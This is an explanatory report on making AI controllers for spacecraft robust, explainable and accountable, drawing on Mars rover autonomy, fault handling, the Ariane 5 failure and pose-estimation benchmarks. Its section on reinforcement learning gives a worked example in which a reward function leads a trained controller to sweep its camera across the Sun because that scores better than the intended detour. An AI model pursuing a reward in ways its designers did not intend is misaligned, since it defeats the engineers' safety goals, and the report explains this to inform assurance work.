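# Robustness, explainability and accountability of AI that controls safety-critical space systems

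## How spacecraft are controlled and where AI enters

A safety-critical space system is a spacecraft, or equipment aboard one, whose failure could kill or injure people, destroy the craft or damage other people's property. Since the 1960s, computers have helped to control such systems by following rules that engineers wrote in advance. Some developers now hand parts of the job to artificial intelligence (AI), including neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. This raises demands for robustness, explainability and accountability. Robust software behaves acceptably across a stated range of disturbances, faults and unfamiliar inputs. Explainable software can give a particular person reasons for its output that the person can understand and use. Accountability means that identified people or bodies must answer for what the system does and bear the consequences. How hard these demands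 are to meet depends on which part of the spacecraft the AI runs.

### The control loop

A spacecraft's control system works in a loop, repeatedly measuring the spacecraft's state, comparing it with the desired state, and acting on the difference. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical chain of layers. A human operator at the top states what the mission needs. A planner, traditionally a person, picks the tasks. Guidance turns each task into a path, and a low-level controller turns the path into commands for thrusters or wheels.

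A satellite about the size of a shoebox may have to turn 60 degrees to photograph something without letting the Sun shine into its camera. Its sensors include a star tracker, which is a small camera that matches stars against a catalogue, and gyroscopes, which measure how fast the satellite is turning. All the sensors are noisy, so a program called the state estimator combines their readings into a best guess of the satellite's orientation (engineers say "attitude") and turning rate. Every later step relies on this estimate, which can differ from the true values.

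The planner has already determined that the picture is worth taking now, given the battery charge and the time left. Guidance then chooses the path of the turn. The shortest turn might sweep the camera across the Sun, so guidance sets intermediate pointing directions, or waypoints, that go around it.

The low-level controller calculates how much torque to apply. Suppose it sets the torque, in some convenient unit, to the remaining angle in degrees minus 20 times the turning rate in degrees per second. When the satellite is at rest with 60 degrees to go, the torque is 60, a firm push. With 44 degrees to go at 2.2 degrees per second, the torque is 44 − 44 = 0, and the satellite coasts. With 20 degrees to go at 1.4 degrees per second, the torque is 20 − 28 = −8, which gently brakes the satellite.

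Reaction wheels supply the torque to change a spacecraft's attitude. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the body turns in the other. If the body is 5,000 times harder to turn than the wheel, turning it at one degree per second requires changing the wheel's speed by about 830 revolutions per minute. To change its orbit, the spacecraft needs thrusters, which use fuel each time they fire.

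The lowest layer, the inner loop, may repeat many times a second, while the planner may run once a day. A good inner loop does not protect against a bad decision in a higher layer, because it will steer the spacecraft accurately even to a dangerous waypoint.

### Faults, safe mode and situations without one

NASA's draft handbook on fault management (2012) distinguishes a failure, the unacceptable performance of an intended function, from a fault, its physical or logical cause. If a wheel bearing in the small satellite starts to drag, the bearing is the fault and the slow turn is the failure. Monitoring software detects that the measured turn rate is below the commanded rate, and further checks isolate the problem to one wheel. The response is to switch to a spare wheel, and the recovery is to resume the turn. How much of this has to happen on board depends on the time to criticality, which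 is how long a failure takes to spread until it irrevocably compromises an objective. Engineers on the ground can deal with a failure if that time is two days, but not if it is two seconds.

When onboard software cannot fix a problem, most spacecraft fall back on safe mode. NASA's draft treats this as a change of goal, in which the craft gives up some aims to preserve others. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a craft in safe mode should have a stable temperature and orientation, take in more power than it uses, transmit a signal, and be able to receive commands without needing any right away. The Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025 during its 71st close pass of the planet. Five days later NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced, in *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), that the probe was working normally.

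Safe mode gives operators time, which helps only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. A Mars rover is well suited to this because it can stop. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Perseverance rover crossed ground so featureless in late 2024 that its visual odometry, which measures progress by tracking features from image to image, kept failing. The resulting faults affected its drives on two days. The planners had days to think about the problem, and for a third drive they switched off the usual check and required one successful measurement every 20 metres, because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after driving 20 metres without making progress.

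A lander cannot pause like this during its descent. NASA's draft handbook lists launch, orbit insertion, flybys and docking as critical events that usually need a "fail-operational" response, which keeps the function going through a failure, rather than a "fail-safe" one. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) collects cases in which such events went wrong. Mars Polar Lander's software cut the engine some 40 metres above the surface because a landing-gear sensor had falsely signalled touchdown while the legs were unfolding, and the software did not check the altimeter. On the asteroid probe NEAR, protective software aborted a major engine burn because the engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low. A command missing from the abort script then left the craft tumbling while its thrusters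 fired thousands of times and wasted fuel. Both failures occurred under ordinary written rules, with no AI in the control chain.

During docking, a spacecraft's response to a fault can also affect a second vehicle. Under the Space Shuttle flight rules that Hayden and Tumer reproduce, the International Space Station's solar arrays had to be out of the line of approach, and on contact both vehicles went into free drift, with no attitude control, so that neither would strain the docking mechanism. A visiting craft that entered safe mode at that moment and swung its panels toward the Sun would risk the strain that the rules were meant to prevent. Backing away may be the better response, but it requires working thrusters and navigation.

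A crewed cabin must have breathable air whether or not anyone has diagnosed a fault, so maintaining power and a radio link is not enough to keep the crew alive. NASA's software handbook therefore lists loss of crew among the catastrophic events that software must help prevent by isolating faults and recovering from them.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Writers on spaceflight often use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably, which causes much confusion. *Autonomy Technologies for Systems of a Moon Base* (Figueroa, 2023) defines an automated system as one that follows a script in which engineers have fixed every allowable course of action beforehand. If something unforeseen happens, the outcome may be unpredictable, or the system may stop and wait for a person. Autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out actions without a person commanding each one. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy*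 (2018) defines autonomy similarly and adds that it is not the same as AI, though it may use AI methods and often builds on automation.

A satellite is automated if it takes a picture at 14:05 every day, and autonomous if it can find cloud over the target and pick another target. It is autonomous whether it recognises the cloud with a trained neural network or with a written rule that counts white pixels. Whether the written rule counts as AI is partly a matter of judgement, because AI has no single accepted definition, as NASA (2018) acknowledged in a briefing.

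Perseverance's Onboard Planner schedules the rover's activities without machine learning. Operators of earlier Mars rovers had to predict how long each activity would take and how much energy it would use. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that they relied on conservative models, which produced tightly constrained schedules. According to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), the Onboard Planner has controlled the rover since 5 October 2023 and adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take. According to slides from JPL (2025), the scheduler runs again whenever the rover wakes, an activity fails, or one ends earlier or later than planned by more than a set margin, and it places activities one after another without revising earlier placements. This saves computing time but presumably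 misses some better schedules.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) calls this "search-based AI" and reports an average of 16 schedule revisions a day. By December 2025 the planner had run for more than 700 Martian days and executed over 12,000 activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised science productivity by more than 10%. The whole gain comes from a procedure that an engineer can read. For assurance, whether software is written or learned therefore matters more than whether it is called AI, because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, traditional spacecraft testing developed around deterministic, rule-based systems.

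### How a learned controller is made

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, none of which individually corresponds to a rule that anyone wrote. In a learned controller, the inputs are the estimated state and the target, and the outputs are commands. A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units each and three outputs, one torque for each axis of rotation, has 5,059 weights, counting the constant terms. This is a realistic size, since Hobbs and colleagues say that controllers of this kind usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units.

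Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error, nearly always in simulation. At each step, the simulator passes the network an observation, the network returns an action, and the simulator computes where the satellite ends up. A reward function, which the engineers write, then scores the result. For the turning satellite, they might subtract one point for each degree of pointing error at each step and 1,000 points if the Sun enters the camera's view. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely, and repeats this over thousands to millions of simulated runs.

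*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) expresses the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now.

The engineers choose the score and leave the behaviour to training, so the behaviour that scores best may not be the one they intended. Suppose the detour around the Sun keeps the camera 30 degrees further off target for 40 steps. The detour loses 1,200 points, while crossing the Sun loses 1,000, so training favours the crossing (ignoring discounting). Raising the penalty makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Lu and colleagues point out more generally that a penalty in the reward can make a network more likely to stay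 within a limit without guaranteeing that it will.

Developers usually freeze a neural network's weights before flight. Training takes far more computing than running a finished network, which a small flight computer can handle. Learning by trial and error is also risky in orbit, where one error may result in the loss of the spacecraft. The strongest reason is that a frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test the same network that will fly. If it kept learning, its behavior would drift away from the test results. Hobbs and colleagues expect that operators will later retrain networks on the ground and send up periodic updates, and that training on board may follow. They write that nobody has yet established concrete steps for verification at these later stages.

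A learned network can handle just part of the control chain. In the 203 papers that Lu and colleagues reviewed, some networks command torque directly, while others tune a conventional controller, give an optimiser a good starting guess or choose the next task. Most of the evidence in those papers comes from simulation.

### What AI does in space in late 2026

Present uses of AI are easiest to sort by how much authority the software has, starting with software that only advises. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) lists mission planning, design and spacecraft data analysis among the uses of AI on the ground, where people can review the output before acting on it. Advising crews is still mostly an ambition. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says a future assistant might help monitor astronauts' life-support systems.

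In the best-known case of AI planning with human approval, Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along waypoints that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had generated. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars.

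The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic says that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, the drivers split the route more finely because ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples more clearly. Both accounts can be true if JPL means the first draft. Either way, people could alter or refuse the plan.

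Software that chooses science targets has narrow authority, since a poor choice wastes a measurement. In 2016 the Curiosity rover, Perseverance's predecessor, began using a program called AEGIS, which finds rocks in camera images, ranks them by criteria that scientists have set, and points a laser instrument at the top-ranked one without waiting for instructions from Earth.

On Mars, software already routinely commands a rover's motion directly. Perseverance's AutoNav software builds a three-dimensional map of hazards as the rover drives and picks a path between waypoints that people on Earth have selected. It also mapped hazards and picked the path on the December drives. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool that lets planners see afterwards why the rover took one path over another. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*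 (2026) reports that AutoNav evaluated the terrain for over 90% of the total distance, compared with about 5% for the first version, on Spirit and Opportunity.

Maimone and colleagues also write that over 90% of the driving was autonomous, but their breakdown up to December 2025 shows that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for only about 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth regardless of what its image processing found. The 90% figure most likely includes drives on which the rover mapped the ground but was not allowed to act on the map. The 75% figure is the better guide for questions of responsibility.

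AutoNav works within limits that engineers set by hand, such as a maximum tilt, which was 16 degrees when the rover landed. Wang's other examples of AI that moves spacecraft are the Starlink satellites' collision-avoidance system and the landing of Falcon 9 boosters, but Wang does not say that either depends on a learned controller. The learned landing guidance in that survey comes from simulated descents. Networks trained by reinforcement learning have steered real spacecraft in a few experiments, mostly by turning small satellites. So in late 2026, most software that directly controls motion is still programmed rather than learned, and the most capable learned models work on the ground, where people check their output.

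Whether a system is safety-critical depends on what its failure could do, not on how much authority it has. A route plan can strand a rover even if engineers have approved it. In 2009, Spirit drove into a sand trap on a route that people had planned, and it never got out.

| Use | Worst plausible result of a failure | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to ground staff or crew | A missed or false warning | Where people have no time or means to check it |
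| AI-planned rover routes | A stuck or overturned rover | Yes |
| Choice of rocks for a laser instrument | A wasted measurement | No |
| Onboard Planner | A drained battery, and possibly the loss of the rover | Yes |
| AutoNav | A stuck or overturned rover | Yes |
| Satellite collision avoidance | A collision that destroys other operators' satellites | Yes |
| Booster landing | Loss of the booster, damage on the ground or at sea | Yes |
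| Learned attitude control of a small satellite | Loss of power or contact, and so of the satellite | Yes, though Hobbs and colleagues consider the risk manageable next to that of changing a craft's path |

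## The argument for stricter requirements in space

Software failures can kill people in many places, and regulators already treat aircraft and nuclear plants strictly. The argument for being stricter still with learned controllers in space has four premises:

1. A failure can kill a crew or lose a craft that nobody can repair.
2. Help often cannot arrive in time.
3. Nobody writes down a learned controller's behaviour, so engineers cannot discover it by reading the requirements or the code.
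4. Engineers cannot gather a long record of use first, because flights are few and many craft are one of a kind.

Each of the four premises also holds for some systems on Earth, but in space all four can hold for the same craft. A driverless car can kill, but it can pull over, and a fleet covers millions of kilometres a year. An airliner cannot pull over, but it has two pilots, and aircraft of its type make many flights a day.

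When they are, confidence in the controller has to come before the flight, because nobody can step in during a failure and there is no long history to consult. It also has to rest on evidence of how the controller behaves, because reading the code will not provide it. The case for showing robustness in advance relies on the four facts and on a moral assumption: nobody should expose other people to a grave and irreversible loss without good reason to think it unlikely. That assumption does not cover an owner who risks only its own satellite.

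### Losses that nobody can repair

Repair in space is rare, and most spacecraft have no prospect of it. Shuttle crews were able to service the Hubble telescope five times because it was in a low orbit and had been built for servicing.

Some owners, however, can afford to lose a spacecraft. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that AstroForge intends its craft to complete the whole mission after separation "without a single command from the ground". If the craft fails, the company mostly loses its own money. The software is still safety-critical, but the company can choose to take that risk, and the attempt will produce flight evidence that others lack.

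This objection holds as long as only the owner bears the loss, but in a crowded orbit others may bear it too. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's Starmind, a plan for up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). About 16,000 active satellites are in orbit today, so the full constellation would multiply the number by more than 60. According to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the first satellites would be deployed by 2033.

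If one in a thousand of the million Starmind satellites failed in orbit, there would be a thousand uncontrolled objects, each about as long as a jumbo jet. Air drag brings down a dead satellite at 500 kilometres within years, but one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, has raised concerns about collisions, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Although a single satellite may be expendable to SpaceX, its failure can endanger every other operator's satellites at that altitude.

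### Help that comes too late

Help from the ground works only if the signal can reach Earth, people can diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and the command can travel back, all within the time to criticality. For the Moon, the signal's round trip takes about 2.6 seconds, which is too long to save a lander that is tipping over but hardly matters for a slow leak.

A radio signal takes about 6 minutes to travel to Mars and back when the planets are closest and, according to *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (2025), up to 42 minutes. When Perseverance landed in February 2021, its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, while the descent lasted about seven. By the time engineers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes.

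Operators sometimes cannot safely send any commands. About every 26 months, at solar conjunction, Mars passes almost behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and hot charged gas around the Sun can corrupt radio signals. A corrupted command could be worse than none, so NASA stops commanding its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks, as it did from 11 to 25 November 2023. A relay satellite well to one side of the Sun could keep a link open, but the signal would have to travel further.

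Signals reach satellites in low Earth orbit almost instantly, but contact is intermittent. In *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, the space investor Martin Halliwell points out that such a satellite is in touch with any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time. It can take hours for a person to notice a problem, approve a response and send it up.

The number of decisions is a further obstacle. Halliwell writes that a mid-size constellation can face dozens of close-approach warnings a day. SpaceX told the FCC that its Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2025. That is about 790 a day, or one every 1.8 minutes, for a fleet of roughly 7,000. A million satellites manoeuvring at the same rate per satellite would make about 113,000 a day, more than one every second. Starmind's actual figure could be higher, because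 crowding increases close approaches, or lower, if SpaceX accepts more risk before moving a satellite. Either way, people could not approve each manoeuvre. The Space Review likewise concludes that no human team can manage such a network in real time.

Delay and volume are reasons for autonomy but not necessarily for machine learning, since written rules can also trigger an avoidance manoeuvre. Delay and volume still add to the argument for stricter requirements, because the distance that makes operators hand over a decision also prevents them from taking it back.

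The premise is weaker for crewed craft, because the crew can intervene. Astronauts near Mars can switch off a faulty controller without asking Earth, and cabin air usually goes bad slowly enough to leave them some time. But they can use that time only if they notice the fault and understand what the software is doing. A crew therefore slightly reduces the need for robustness but increases the need for explanations.

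### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

In civil aviation, engineers turn requirements into a precise specification and the specification into code, and they can trace each step back. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that tests of the most critical software must make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. For example, if a written rule fires a thruster when the tilt exceeds 5 degrees and the wheels are at full speed, testers can try it with each condition true and false.

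A small neural network with 5,059 weights contains no rule like that. Every input passes through much the same multiplications and additions, so a single test runs most of the program but shows the output for only one input. Goodloe, a NASA researcher, says that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm". The training examples are often the closest thing to a specification, but they do not define what the network should do with an input unlike any of them. Goodloe gives the example of a program that recognises birds in photographs. Its developers may have gigabytes of pictures, but nobody can write down exactly what a hummingbird looks like.

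The premise is weaker for control than for perception. "Keep the camera at least 20 degrees from the Sun" is a precise requirement, whether a network or a written rule steers. Goodloe gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can specify what a learned version must do. They still cannot determine its behaviour by inspecting its weights, but they know which requirements to check it against.

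A more basic objection is that readable software fails too. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a few lines of ordinary code. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and motion. Their software came from Ariane 4 and included a routine for aligning the unit before launch. The routine had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because on Ariane 4 this had made it easier to restart a countdown after a late hold.

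The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that maximum about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. Engineers had protected four of seven such variables against this error. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing that those values could not grow too large.

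The standby unit shut itself down, and a fraction of a second later the active unit did the same. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket swung more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, started to break up, and destroyed itself and four scientific satellites at an altitude of almost 4 kilometres.

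On 19 July, an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported that it had traced the loss to that one conversion and reproduced the failure in simulation. The specification for the units had left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody had tested the units against it.

Readable code does not make a rocket safe, and the argument should not assume that it does. Readability let the Ariane 5 investigators find an exact cause and an obvious repair. If a neural network had produced the bad output, they could have found the input that triggered it, but they would have had no faulty line to correct, and retraining the network might have changed its response to other inputs. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, describes a choice between rule-based autonomy, which is "certifiable but brittle", and learned autonomy, which is capable but hard to verify.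 Ariane 5 illustrates the brittleness. The other three premises also apply to written software, so the demand for evidence before flight applies to both written and learned software, though the evidence is harder to get for learned software.

### No long record to rely on

Engineers who rely only on a controller's flight record need 2,995 consecutive flights without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000. They need that many because a controller with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power 2,995) of completing them all. The Space Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years and lost two crews. Even if all 135 flights had succeeded, engineers could have been 95% confident only that it failed on fewer than about one flight in 45. Learned controllers have far less flight experience than the Shuttle had.

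One reply is that engineers have validated autonomous guidance before. On a panel at a small-satellite conference, Lee, of the satellite-servicing company Katalyst, denied that trust was the limiting factor and pointed to the record of cruise missiles (White, 2026). Missiles do have to navigate without help, and their record shows that validation is possible. But missiles are built in large numbers, and armed forces can use some of them up in tests, which they couldn't do with a single Mars lander. The missiles' record also comes from their own guidance software, operating in the atmosphere.

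The premise is false for large constellations. Starlink has a long record of manoeuvres, and SpaceX could launch Starmind in small batches and learn from each one. The remaining danger is that identical software fails in identical ways. Ariane 5's standby unit gave no protection because it ran the same code on almost the same data. Similarly, one bad update could disable thousands of satellites at once, even if they had all worked well before it.

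### What explainability and accountability need in addition

To show that anyone must understand the controller or answer for it, the argument needs a further premise, that people remain responsible for what the software does. Whoever decides to fly the software must answer to those whose lives or property it puts at risk, and whoever has the authority to overrule it must be able to use that authority sensibly. Accountability follows directly from this premise, and explainability follows to the extent that these people need reasons for the software's decisions to do their part.

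Astronauts and accident investigators need different explanations of an AI controller's behavior. Goodloe advises asking "explain what and to who?" An astronaut with ten minutes to decide whether to override a controller needs a short account of what it is doing and why. An accident investigator needs a record of its inputs and internal values, like the one from an aircraft's black box. After the Ariane 5 failure, investigators recovered the inertial reference units from the debris and read the stored error data. Nobody could recover such data from a wreck on Mars, so a craft there would have to transmit its record before contact ended.

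Some engineers would object that a controller with a proof of safety needs no explanation. Goodloe comes close to this view. A recorder helps to find the cause of an accident, but Goodloe judges that it does not really improve assurance. Technical explanations help developers to debug, but Goodloe considers their effect on assurance unclear. Explanations for users are meant to increase trust, but people often misplace trust, and it matters more that the system deserves it. The objection seems right for a low-level controller that adjusts torque many times a second, because nobody could read its reasons in time.

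The case for relying on proof is less convincing higher up the control chain. A proof shows that a controller meets its specification under certain assumptions. When an error occurred on Ariane 5, its inertial reference units reported the failure and shut down, as their specification required. A proof of that behaviour would have been correct, but the rocket would still have been lost. Someone has to judge whether the assumptions fit the current situation, and to do so they need to know what the controller is relying on. Experiments are needed to show whether explanations improve such judgements.

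### The cost of holding back, and the dispute over readiness

Strict requirements can also do harm by keeping useful software off spacecraft. SpaceNews (2017) reported that planning each day of the Curiosity rover's activities took eight hours. NASA wanted Perseverance to gather 20 samples in about 28 months, which was impossible without AI because the rover would have spent too much time waiting for instructions. In Supercluster's *Put yourself in Curiosity’s shoes (technically, wheels.)*, Tara Estlin of JPL said that the mission could not meet its main goals without better self-driving. A satellite in orbit may be hit while it waits for approval.

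The best reply is that the requirements should be set by comparing a controller with whatever would otherwise fly, not with perfection. But the alternative to a learned controller is often hand-written software, which produced most of Perseverance's gains in driving and scheduling. A learned controller has to outperform such software by enough to justify the extra work of assuring it. Goodloe thinks the most compelling uses are in perception, where no effective conventional solution exists. Engineers also find specifications hardest to write for perception, so learned software is often most useful where it is hardest to assure.

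In 2026 this disagreement reached the general press. In a Space.com article, Halliwell argues that AI is already taking over routine decisions on single satellites, across constellations and in the networks that link them, and that a person supervising an AI-managed fleet is "becoming the only way these systems can keep working at all". One example is a US Air Force Research Laboratory demonstration in which a neural network controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit with no human in the loop. Halliwell was chief technology officer of the satellite operator SES, so the description of operations deserves weight. Halliwell is also a partner in a firm that invests in space companies, and so has an interest in the conclusion. On 7 August Space.com replaced the article with a significantly revised version, which now says that operators still set the rules and can step in.

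Other developers of such systems are also optimistic. Stanford University (2025) announced the first use of AI to help control a robot on the International Space Station, the free-flying Astrobee. Banerjee, one of the researchers, said it showed that robots can move faster "without sacrificing safety". The result is encouraging, but it is limited to one small robot in a familiar cabin.

Tremper (2026) argues in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to steer through the unknown and keep travellers safe. Science News' *Space tech* (2026), a newsletter based on Tremper's reporting, says that AI models handle unprecedented events poorly and that such events are common in space, so human experts should remain the ultimate decision makers. Some specialists have raised similar concerns. AFRL (2024), the Air Force laboratory behind Halliwell's example, wrote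 in a fact sheet that operators still found autonomy at the level of a whole craft or mission untrustworthy, partly because of its opaqueness and brittleness.

The two camps are partly discussing different decisions. Halliwell's best cases, such as dodging debris or routing data, are frequent and similar, so operators can check performance against thousands of earlier ones. The newsletter is about unprecedented events, for which there is no such record. Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise*, also find that AI affects space work unevenly, and expect the greatest effect where there is a lot of data to analyse.

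They do conflict over who makes the final decision. People cannot make every final decision for a craft descending to Mars or a constellation that manoeuvres every second. In those cases they can decide only beforehand, by setting limits and judging the evidence. They would still have to do this if the model were more intelligent. A more capable model might well answer Tremper's objection, but its developers still could not work out its behaviour from its weights, and it would have no track record on its first flight.

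## Robustness and how it is measured

Without a long flight record, engineers who claim before launch that a controller is robust have to state which behaviour is acceptable and over what range of conditions. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance from ECSS, the body that writes Europe's space engineering standards, defines two kinds of robustness. Global robustness is the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Local robustness is the extent to which similar inputs produce interchangeable responses. No spacecraft copes with every abnormal input, so global robustness is unattainable if taken literally. Engineers therefore have to list the disturbances, faults and unfamiliar inputs they mean, and measure the controller against that list.

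### Neighbouring terms

Accuracy is closeness to the true value. A network that estimates another satellite's orientation can be accurate to 1.5 degrees on computer-generated pictures but wrong by 35 degrees on photographs, so it is not robust to that change of input.

ECSS defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its function under specified conditions for a specified time. A star tracker can be reliable without being robust to sunlight if it runs for ten years without a fault but cannot detect stars whenever the Sun comes close to its field of view.

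Stability means that a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. A satellite may recover from every small disturbance but fail to stop a fast tumble, because its reaction wheels reach their top speed first.

Resilience is the ability to keep operating after an error or fault. It overlaps with robustness to faults, but a system can be resilient without being robust. For example, the Juno probe entered safe mode twice in 2025. Safe mode suspended its normal work, so the probe was not robust to whatever triggered it, but its quick recovery showed resilience.

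Robustness is different from safety, which concerns avoiding harm. A repair craft that backs away from its target whenever it sees an unusual image is safe, but it is not robust if it never docks. A lander that holds its commanded path through every gust is robust, but it is unsafe if that path ends on a boulder.

### Two formal versions

Local robustness is a property of a network f at an input x:

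whenever |x′ − x| ≤ e, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ d

In words, every input within distance e of x gives an output within distance d of f(x). Which inputs this covers depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the largest change in any single pixel, faint camera noise falls within e, but moving the Sun by 30 degrees does not, because shadows shift and thousands of pixels change completely, even though the satellite is the same and has not moved.

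Closed-loop robustness is a property of the whole craft, including its controller, sensors and thrusters. Let s(t) be the craft's state at time t:

for every s(0) in X₀ and every disturbance w in W, s(t) is in S at all times t

In words, the state stays in the safe set S for every starting state in X₀ and every disturbance in W.

Local robustness does not imply closed-loop robustness. A network that always commands zero torque is perfectly robust locally, with d equal to 0 however large e is. But if the satellite is drifting towards the Sun at 0.01 degrees per second, it will turn 36 degrees in an hour without being corrected. A controller can also be robust in closed loop without being locally robust. For example, one that fires a thruster at full power once the error passes 2 degrees gives very different outputs at 1.99 and 2.01 degrees, but may still keep the craft safe indefinitely. ECSS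 therefore treats the two as separate properties to verify, and methods exist for proving each.

A claim of closed-loop robustness is meaningful only if the sets are stated. Suppose the satellite whose controller sets the torque to the remaining angle minus 20 times the turning rate is at rest on target and must stay within 5 degrees of it. A steady outside torque of 4 units pushes it to 4 degrees, where the controller's torque balances the push. This satellite does not overshoot, so a varying torque of up to 4 units cannot push it further. The controller is therefore robust if W contains only torques of up to 4 units, but not if W contains a steady torque of 6. The starting set also matters, because if the satellite starts on target but turning at 2 degrees per second, it swings out by about 7.4 degrees even with no disturbance.

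The operating domain records such limits for the whole system. ECSS calls it the "operational design domain", describes it as a range of values for each operating parameter, and advises engineers to check that their training and test data cover it. For a camera, the domain includes the range of brightness and the backgrounds. The handbook warns that performance can fall if inputs shift towards a part of the domain where the network is weaker, even if every input remains within the tested range.

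### Unfamiliar images

A spacecraft sent to repair or remove a dead satellite needs to know the satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the spacecraft's camera. Engineers can rarely photograph the target in orbit beforehand, so they train neural networks on computer-generated images.

To measure this effect, Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) published *SPEED+*, a set of 59,960 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a half-size model of it. One robot arm held the model in a dark room at Stanford while another moved the camera, and tracking cameras recorded the true pose. Glowing panels imitated sunlight reflected from the Earth in 6,740 of the photographs (the "lightbox" set), and a powerful lamp imitated direct sunlight in the other 2,791 (the "sunlamp" set).

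| Network | Trained on | Synthetic images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRN, tested by Park and colleagues | Synthetic | 3.7° | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| HigherHRNet, tested by Park and colleagues | Synthetic | 1.5° | 34.7° | 47.8° |
| Best competition entries, 2022 (two teams) | Synthetic and some photographs | – | 3.2° | 2.7° |
| *FastPose-ViT* | Synthetic | – | 12.3° | 18.3° |
| Church and Nikolian | Synthetic | – | 1.17° | 1.56° |

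The figures are average errors in orientation. Random guessing would give an average error of about 126 degrees. If a satellite's grappling point is 1 metre from its centre, an error of 47.8 degrees can misplace that point by 81 centimetres, while an error of 1.56 degrees misplaces it by less than 3 centimetres.

When Park and colleagues trained KRN on the laboratory photographs themselves, its error on other laboratory photographs was only 5 to 6 degrees. Most of the original error therefore came from the difference between the training and test images, which researchers call the domain gap, rather than from the difficulty of the photographs. The team also tested KRN on 25 photographs of Tango in orbit. Its errors were distributed much as they were on the laboratory photographs, which is some evidence, though from very few images, that the laboratory is a fair substitute for space.

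Five years later, the gap has almost closed on this test. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) kept the three-stage design of *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024). The software crops the image around the satellite, a network marks 11 known points on it, and a geometric calculation turns those points into a pose. For the network, they adjusted DINOv3, a large vision model from Meta with 840 million weights, using only synthetic images. Size alone did not help. When they left a 300-million-weight version of DINOv3 unadjusted and trained only the final layers, it was wrong by more than 30 degrees on 18% of lightbox images and 29% of sunlamp images.

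Newer networks are not always more robust. *FastPose-ViT* (2025), which outputs the pose directly without the geometric step, appeared three years after the competition and has several times the error of the competition's winners. Park and colleagues had already noticed in 2021 that HigherHRNet, which produces a map of where each point is likely to be, lost less accuracy on photographs than networks of other designs.

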